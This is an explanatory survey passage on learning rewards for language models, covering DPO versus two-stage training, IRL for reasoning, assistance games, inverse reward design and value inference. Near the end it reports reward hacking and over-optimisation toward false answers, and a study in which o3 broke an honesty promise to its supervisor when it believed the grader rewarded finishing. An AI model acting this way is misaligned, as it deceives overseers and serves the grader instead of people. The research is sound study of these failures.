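Reward models might also benefit more from varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset, in which the starting model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. When both methods began from the same model, the two-stage method merely matched DPO. But applying it to the DPO-trained model still improved that model, which this explanation doesn't predict.

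The last of these explanations is that reward models work better on unfamiliar text. Swamy and colleagues did find this when they used reward models to pick the best of several new summaries. But the reward models were also more accurate on familiar text than the scores implied by DPO, even though both were trained on the same comparisons and started from the same network. This may be why they did better on new text, but the explanation doesn't account for their higher accuracy on familiar text.

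### A simple judge in a large network

Swamy and colleagues find the best-supported explanation to be a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The 3-SAT MDP was an extreme case, since a small circuit can check a solution that may take exponentially long to find. They hypothesise that summarising has a smaller gap of the same kind, and that training can exploit it even when the reward and policy networks are the same size.

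Training tends to find simple functions when they fit the data, even though a large network can represent very complicated ones. If a simple reward explains people's choices, the first stage is likely to find it with relatively few comparisons. The second stage then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies. This saving, the same as in the maze, depends on how simple a function the network has learned, not on how much memory the reward model takes up.

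It may seem that DPO should get the same benefit, because its policy also defines a reward. But DPO has to build that reward out of a probability for each token, and the probability of an early token depends on everything that might follow. Swamy and colleagues point out that these probabilities act as a value function. If r(ξ) is the reward of a finished text ξ, the value of adding token a to the text s is

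$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{r(\xi)}$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each either A or B, and the rewards are 0 for AA, 3 for AB, and 2 for both BA and BB. The reward model needs one of these numbers to judge a finished answer, but the policy has to combine them to choose the first token. The value of A is log(e⁰ + e³) = 3.05 and the value of B is log(e² + e²) = 2.69, so the policy should start with A 59% of the time. The summaries in the experiment had up to 53 tokens, and the sum runs over every possible way of finishing the text. Circuit-complexity results have shown that a value function can be far harder to compute than the reward function it is derived from.

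The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should disappear when an answer has only one token. Nothing follows that token, so its value equals its reward and the policy is no harder to learn than the reward. Swamy and colleagues tested a similar case by asking for two-word summaries, and an added round of two-stage training improved the DPO model's win rate by about one percentage point at most.

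They also tried a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A network could compute this score exactly only if it had stored the reference summary for every post, and it could then write a perfect summary by copying, so judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The two-stage method brought no improvement in this test. The model had not already reached the highest possible score, because a second pass of ordinary DPO raised its score slightly.

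Both results fit the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for one model to beat another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the summary somebody wrote for a new post, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis also predicts that the two-stage method will lose its advantage with enough data, but its lead held steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was far too small to show the loss. More direct evidence comes from reward models of different sizes. When the researchers used them to pick the best of several summaries, models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as models of the same size, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging a summary doesn't need as large a network as writing one.

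### A rival explanation, and a proof

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that the reward implied by a policy is often less accurate than a separate reward model, but they dispute that this happens because the policy has to learn to generate good answers.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on examples of right and wrong routes, the implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out the right route in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the same Pythia model never wrote a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on how much training has changed a route's probability.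 If the probability of a correct route rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, its reward rises by 2.3β, but the model will still almost never produce it.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to implicit rewards' sensitivity to wording. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may lower it for a paraphrase. In one experiment, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. When the researchers reworded the answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

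The difference is smaller on ordinary data, and it can go the other way. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on a set of general chat comparisons, using six language models, and got these average accuracies:

| Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

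The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters also scored low on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, averaging 55.4. Four separate reward models of about the same size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models were trained differently, however, so this comparison is much less controlled.

Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why two-stage training produces better policies. But Swamy and colleagues counted the higher accuracy of separate reward models as evidence for their hypothesis, and sensitivity to wording is now another plausible cause of that difference in accuracy. It could also explain part of the difference between the policies.

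*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers firmer support with a theorem about a task in which the true reward depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to a few features has an error of the order of (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n. For ten relevant features out of 10,000, these are about 92/n and 10,000/n, so DPO would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. Both methods could represent the right answer, but the two-stage method learns faster because its first stage can look for a sparse reward, while DPO's formula hides the sparsity. Ng and Russell built the same preference for simplicity into IRL with their L1 penalty. The task is artificial, though, and nobody knows how sparse people's preferences between real answers are.

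### Learning from expert answers

Comparisons are expensive to collect, but expert answers are plentiful. They are usually used for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict each token of the expert's answer from the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so the quadratic limit on a clone's extra mistakes applies here too. The alternative is to infer a reward from the expert answers with IRL and then train the model on that reward.

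One reason to expect an improvement is that experts solve the same problem in different ways, and a cloned policy has to learn all of them. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a theoretical result that in such cases the cloned policy's shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, while a learned verifier's error is inversely proportional to the number itself. A hundred times as much data would cut the policy's shortfall to a tenth and the verifier's error to a hundredth.

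Contrasting the expert's answers with the model's own doesn't by itself improve on fine-tuning. Swamy and colleagues examine a simple version of a method called SPIN, which makes the expert's answers more probable and the model's own samples less probable. They prove that on average it changes the model in exactly the same way as fine-tuning. The model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the adjustments from its own samples cancel out. To do better, a method needs something more, such as a separate judge.

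Researchers began applying IRL to language models at scale in about 2024. Swamy and colleagues cite *Imitating language via scalable inverse reinforcement learning*, by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), as one of several early results in which IRL methods beat plain next-token prediction. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar, whose survey describes text generation as an MDP, also trained a classifier on demonstrations and used it to choose the best of several answers.

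More recent work applies the idea to reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train this skill with reinforcement learning and an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a numerical answer with the right one. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the checker with a learned critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question and has to identify the expert's. The model gets a reward when the critic picks the wrong one. The method resembles GAIL and shares its weakness, which is that the critic can only guess once the model is as good as the expert. Cai and colleagues therefore let the critic declare a tie, which earns both the critic and the model a partial reward.

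They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a way of combining four numbers to make 24, on general mathematics problems from a collection called DeepMath, and on writing poems. The figures are percentages of correct answers, or for poetry the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's:

| Task and model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | Learned critic | Automatic checker |
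|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

On DeepMath, the largest model gained 15.2 points over fine-tuning, but not all of this is due to the learned reward. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer at once, while the model trained with the critic could reason for up to 2,048 tokens first. The gain over other methods that encourage reasoning, which is a fairer comparison, was 8.2 points.

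In the Countdown puzzle, the trained model tried a combination, got a result that was too high, and went back to try another. So although a language model can't delete a token, one that reasons can learn through practice to correct its mistakes before it answers. The trained model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 40.7%.

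None of this shows that the reward is compact. The same network served as both critic and policy, and giving the critic its own network lowered the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 39.4%. The critic also had to reason before deciding. Without that step, accuracy fell to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted AIRL to reasoning and scored the steps as well as the answer. They compared their method with fine-tuning for three models on three sets of questions. The best of its three versions beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The gains were 14 to 16 points on school arithmetic problems, but only 1.7 to 2.5 points in the other four wins. One model did worse than its fine-tuned version on both science and medical questions.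 The version that scored every token was unstable, and in one case reached only 38.4% where fine-tuning reached 70.1%.

The researchers also used rewards learned from two other models, in some cases on different kinds of questions, to choose among 16 answers from a third model. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. This is evidence that the reward can be carried over to other models in a way that a fine-tuned policy can't. The reward also helped to locate mistakes. When the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution, the score for one model dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the error in 81% of cases, compared with 33% by chance.

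However, the method treats a model's reasoning as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The questions had short answers, so this worked much like an automatic checker. The results show that a reward can be learned from expert solutions, but not that the method would work where answers are long and no two experts would write the same one.

### Tasks that are hard to judge

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested long answers of this kind, including mathematical proofs. The model wrote some reasoning and received a reward that depended on how probable the expert's answer then became, without a trained critic. Using the probability itself failed, because the probability of any particular long text is practically zero. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.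 Using the logarithm avoided this problem, and on questions with short, checkable answers it worked about as well as an automatic checker or better. On long answers it only matched fine-tuning, and the model cut its reasoning to almost nothing, which in effect turned the method back into fine-tuning.

The poetry result seems to support the opposite conclusion, since the learned critic won about four times as many comparisons as fine-tuning. But GPT-5 was the judge, and readers of poetry may have different tastes. The DeepMath result is harder to explain under Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. Cai and colleagues chose those problems because checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch, which should leave little or no gap in difficulty between checking and solving, yet the critic still helped. One possible reason is that the critic was always given the expert's answer, so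 when the two answers agreed, it could call a tie without solving the problem.

Outside training, there is usually no expert answer to compare with. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that judges that are accurate, need few resources and are hard to fool exist only in formal domains, such as computer-checked proofs, running code and games with fixed rules. A poor judge reduces the benefit of a learned reward. In a simulation, a judge whose scores had a 0.5 correlation with true quality picked the answer it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved only half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. Training harder against a flawed reward model can even make true quality start to fall.

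Shi and colleagues show that the order reverses when the reward model can't represent what people want but the language model can represent the best policy. DPO then does at least as well as the two-stage method, and sometimes better, even with unlimited data. This could happen if the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in an early OpenAI system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. It could also happen if good answers follow a simple pattern but the reasons for preferring them are complicated, as in the row of rooms where the best policy was always to go right. The two-stage method has the advantage if the only limitation is that the language model can't represent the best policy. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also concludes that the better choice depends on what the models can express and how much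 data there is.

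## Why might learning a reward align an AI with human values?

Another hope for inverse reinforcement learning is that an AI could work out what people value from what they do, and then act on those values in situations nobody has faced before. This is harder to test than whether a learned reward works better than a copied policy, because researchers can usually check that against something such as a driver's actual route or a judge's verdict on a summary.

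The argument starts from the difficulty of writing a purpose down correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly tip the dirt out and clean it up again. A designer can fix that flaw after seeing it, but a more capable machine may find flaws that nobody has thought of. People's behaviour contains a lot of evidence about what they value. Machine learning is good at picking one hypothesis out of a vast set when there are enough data, so perhaps it could use this evidence to pick out the right reward function. A reward function can also score outcomes that no human has ever brought about, which a record of human actions doesn't include.

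### Imitation, narrow and ambitious value learning

The least demanding aim is for an AI to imitate people. An imitator does roughly what a person would have done, which limits both the harm and the good it can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An imitator has no cure to copy, because nobody can demonstrate one.

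*Narrow value learning* aims to produce the behaviour people want within some domain. It can go beyond imitation, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. The domain may be as small as what someone likes to eat or as large as helping her to reach her goals in life, but the method is not guaranteed to work outside it. Most work on IRL is of this kind, including the work on simulated drivers and the helicopter.

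In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. The aim is that an AI that maximises this function more capably than people can will make the world better for them than they could themselves. Shah treats this as a way of defining good behaviour, and assumes unlimited data and computing time. The learner may even put a person in a simulated world with false memories and observe what she does. In practice, an AI might act on the utility function before it has finished learning, or meet situations where what it has learned no longer holds. Even setting these problems aside, Shah thinks ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

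### A robot that fetches coffee

Suppose a robot watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that she wants coffee. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, and may take the last cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising *her* reward. Watching her changes the robot's estimate of that reward, but not its objective.

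They turn this into a game for two players, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which later writers also call an *assistance game*. It is an MDP in which both a human and a robot act, and both receive the same reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where s is the state, a^H and a^R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ, and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because the two share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither receives anything for teaching or learning as such. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information.

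In their main example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it would infer from the two staples that θ is somewhere below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own two items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

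Doing what would be optimal if she were alone is therefore a poor way to teach. If both players take the teaching into account, she should make one of each whenever this leads to the higher total. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so she switches at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. Under the assumptions of ordinary IRL, she would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

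Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned by maximum entropy IRL from a demonstration on a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had lower regret after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. However, both demonstrators were programs, and the teaching one knew exactly how the robot would interpret its demonstration.

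A robot that doesn't expect teaching can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns to place blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, one block must go at the side and one on top, in either order. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants A. If it assumes that she is working alone, she puts the next block at the side for certain if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. After seeing a block go there, its probability for A is

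$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b starts at 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot still expects B and completes it by putting its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes B by putting its own at the side. Whenever b is below a third, she can do nothing to get shape A.

A robot that expects to be taught reasons instead that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top, where its meaning would be clear, so a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games like this one, a robot can identify the goal from a single move by reasoning this way. Critics have objected that this reasoning misleads the robot if the person isn't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least makes the robot respond more to what she does.

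### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers tested assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

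A standard reinforcement learning method failed, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and uses the predictions to search for useful actions. The researchers compared it with a network that had learned to predict players' moves, and with the same network after further training to copy an expert assistant. With a simulated player, the results were:

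| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players gave AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero would break the others like it.

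The copying assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so it was a weak baseline, and the researchers did not test an assistant trained with RLHF. The result is also stronger evidence about identifying someone's goal than about learning values. Laidlaw and colleagues knew in advance that the goal was a house and how to score one, and they trained the other assistant with the true score.

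Assistance games also give a rule for when to ask a question. Suppose an assistant thinks a vague request means coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. The assistant can expect a value of 6 if it acts at once and 9 if it asks first, so it should ask. If the probability of coffee were 0.95, acting would be worth 9.5, so it shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask at the original 0.6 if the user can correct a mistake afterwards and doing so subtracts 2, since acting is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2.

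*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model assistant that estimates these quantities. It lists what the user might mean, simulates possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

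The users in this test were also language models, and such users can be too cooperative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that its simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal when the assistant asked whether there was anything else it should know. The assistant learned to keep asking this, so training required a stricter simulated user.

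There are also theoretical limits. Even with only ten possible preferences and ten actions each, a human and an assistant have 10²⁰ pairs of policies to choose from. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods that provably learn to play such games over many rounds. With these methods, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. This limit applies to the worst case, and real tasks may be easier.

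### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer's choice of reward function is also behaviour that reveals what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching the target and penalises it for driving on grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava, which Alice never thought about, and may drive into it if it takes her reward function literally.

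But Alice wrote that function for places without lava, where any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour. Her silence is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless. Write w̃ for the weights she chose, w for the weights she really has in mind, and φ̃ for the features that the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it followed w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

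$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. In words, she probably chose weights that produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each w. One way to approximate the answer is to work out how the robot would behave in training, treat that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice, and run maximum entropy IRL on them.

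The robot is now uncertain about lava, but it also needs to plan cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves six moves, each with a reward of −1, and the lava is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that plans for the average reward takes the shortcut. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is the best rule when the probabilities are right, but here the equal probabilities only reflect the robot's ignorance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case across the reward functions it considers plausible. If the lava is worth −20, the shortcut earns 14 less than the detour, so the robot goes round.

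In simulations, this robot mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types, because it then had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution has a drawback, because the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that it should ask Alice about such things.

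### Rewards under strong optimisation

A reward learned for imitation has to be accurate only near the demonstrated behaviour. An AI that acts on learned values chooses the behaviour with the highest learned reward, so the reward has to be accurate for that behaviour. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low error on the training data does not ensure low regret.

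A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model gives plain answers 89.99% of the time, good answers 10% of the time and impressive but false answers once in 10,000. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The reward model gets the first two exactly right but gives the false answers 2. Its average error on the model's own answers is only 0.0002. Now train the model with the usual penalty β for moving away from where it started, so that each answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(r/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation:

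| β | Average score from the reward model | False answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1.07 | 12% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.96 | 96% | 0.04 |

In *over-optimisation*, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then collapses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in real training. High scores correlate with real quality at first, until the model reaches unfamiliar outputs where superficial features determine the score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for judging a reward model by the policy it leads to, as well as by its error on the original data.

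One remedy is to keep the reward model up to date. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it at intervals and gives more weight to the examples the current policy would be likely to produce. This significantly improved results in summarising and chat. But the method can only reweight examples people have judged, and a set of 5,000 answers from the model above would probably contain no false ones to reweight.

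More data doesn't help if the learner misreads people's choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a task with three states. Picture them as an ordinary day, worth 0, a day in an airport lounge, worth −1, and a day on holiday, worth 100. The only way to the holiday is through the lounge, and after each holiday it takes an average of 100 ordinary days to reach the lounge again. Going on holiday whenever possible therefore earns an average of (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97, a day.

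Someone who chooses the lounge over another day at home does so to go on holiday. The usual way of fitting a reward to such choices assumes that she likes the lounge itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between single steps, this method recovers the value function instead of the reward. Here it would score the lounge at about 97 and the holiday at 99. The best plan for that reward is to stay in the lounge forever, which is the worst possible life by her own standards. A much smaller error can lead to the same plan. If the learned reward is right except that it gives the lounge 5, staying there earns 5 a day, while going on holiday earns about 1.

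How much would a designer have to tell an AI to rule out such results? In the 2026 paper on catastrophe, the same researchers prove a lower bound on the number of bits I that the AI's reward function must contain about the true one:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d(v \,\|\, q)$$

Here v is the lowest acceptable result, on a scale where the best is 1, and q is roughly the result of maximising a reward function chosen at random. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two biased coins with probabilities v and q are. The number p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to cover many alternatives.

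If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, then d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons. That is a lot of work but feasible, though Marklund and colleagues believe the real numbers are far larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

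The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets groups of outcomes share the same reward, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. A reward function is compact because the rewards it assigns are related. If a few dozen weights determined what people want, a few hundred bits might be enough to specify them. The bound is therefore most worrying if human values have no short description.

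Marklund and colleagues also prove that a little information about the true reward can be useful if the optimisation is weak enough, as in the middle rows of the table above. But weak optimisation also limits what the AI can achieve. They suggest that an AI should keep learning what people want while it acts, as in an assistance game, but leave open when that would be enough.

### What developers use besides demonstrations

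In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues objected that demonstrations are a clumsy way to express wishes. Somebody who wants a quieter aeroplane can ask for one, and could tell a quiet one from a noisy one, but can't demonstrate how to design it. This is a reason not to rely on demonstrations alone, but an AI can still learn a reward from other evidence, such as comparisons, corrections, answers to questions and written instructions.

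Demonstrations still matter in the early stages of training a language model, but developers now get the reward mostly from other sources. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists human judgements, labels from other AI systems and programs that check the answer. Developers can also derive a reward from a written *constitution*, a statement of principles such as being helpful, harmless and honest, and can combine several of these sources.

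A person who rates a model's answers can be fooled, and the model is then rewarded for deceiving her. If she rates one answer at a time, the model also has little reason to ask what she meant, because a question rarely looks like a good answer. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games instead. A language model would talk to a simulated user with a hidden task, and a judge that knew the task would score the whole conversation. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the model would score higher by fixing bugs she hadn't noticed. The proposal is only a sketch, and it would still depend on the judge being right.

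### Do human values form a reward function?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that they may not. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may think neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. A reward function has no way to express this, because it gives each career a number, and one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. (Zhi-Xuan is nevertheless one of the researchers behind the assistant that weighs up whether to ask a question. One can use a reward for a household task without believing that all of a person's values fit into one.)

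People also contradict themselves, which might seem to leave them with no true utility function. In the comments below the essay on ambitious value learning, Shah replies that one could, in theory, rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best and find a utility function for which it is optimal. This requires that such a ranking exists, which the choice of career calls into question. And even if some function fits, it may not be short or easy to learn, as with the reward for copying a policy. Shah's more useful point is that the learned function needn't be exact, because an AI that misses the perfect target may still do something only slightly worse.

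A harder problem, raised by a commenter, is that a person with different experiences would have had different values. Shah agrees that if no set of values stays fixed, any plan to have an AI maximise a person's utility function is doomed. One proposal is for the AI to start from the person as she is now and first learn how she wants her life to go while she works out what she values. But this assumes that she is right about how she wants her life to go in the meantime, and assumptions about where people go wrong are hard to justify.

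### A model may not adopt the reward it was trained on

Even if developers trained a model on a perfect reward function, the model might learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigate one such substitute, the verdict of the *grader*, the process that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell these aims apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. In one copy's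 documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The contrast between grader and leaders matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that everyone else valued it too.

They applied this to an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In a programming task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The later version broke it 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three copies of another model, one to please the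 grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leaders. The method identified the right aim each time.

These measurements show that training with a reward can make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. They cover mainly programming tasks and unreleased versions of o3, so they don't show how released models behave. More varied training tasks may not prevent this sensitivity, because a model that predicts its grader correctly scores well on all of them.

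One reply is that the problem comes from using a reward to train a policy, and that a machine could instead keep the inferred reward separate and plan with it, as Shah's definition of ambitious value learning requires. AssistanceZero comes close, predicting the player's goal and then searching for actions that serve it. But the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy network act alone. Planning takes extra computing time, so a developer would have a reason to deploy only the trained policy.

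## Can values be recovered from people who make mistakes?

Even if developers could make an AI pursue exactly the reward function they inferred from people's behaviour, they would still have to infer the right one, and people procrastinate, forget things and give in to temptation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated this difficulty from the practical ones in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the *easy goal inference problem*, we have a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, along with unlimited computing time, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only compared with the real one, in which data and computing time are limited. Christiano thought it was still wide open.

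Better prediction can't solve this problem, because the table already predicts the person's actions perfectly. An AI that followed the table would repeat her mistakes. To do better than she does, it needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" of IRL. For driving from one place to another, a simple model with random errors is roughly right. For designing a city or running a company it probably isn't, and he expects a realistic model of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Machine learning can't fit such a model in the usual way, because the table doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

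### One smoker, four planners

To study this problem mathematically, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The learner knows π completely and has to find the right pair among those that fit.

Take someone who can either smoke or abstain, and who smokes. Suppose she wants either to smoke (a reward of 1 for smoking and −1 for abstaining) or to abstain (the reverse). A planner has to settle what she does in each case, so there are four possible planners:

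| Planner | If she wants to smoke | If she wants to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | smokes | abstains |
| Perverse | abstains | smokes |
| Addicted | smokes | smokes |
| Ascetic | abstains | abstains |

Four of the eight pairs lead to smoking, and each reward appears in two of them. An observer who starts by giving all eight pairs the same probability will think she is as likely to want to abstain as to want to smoke, no matter how many times they see her smoke.

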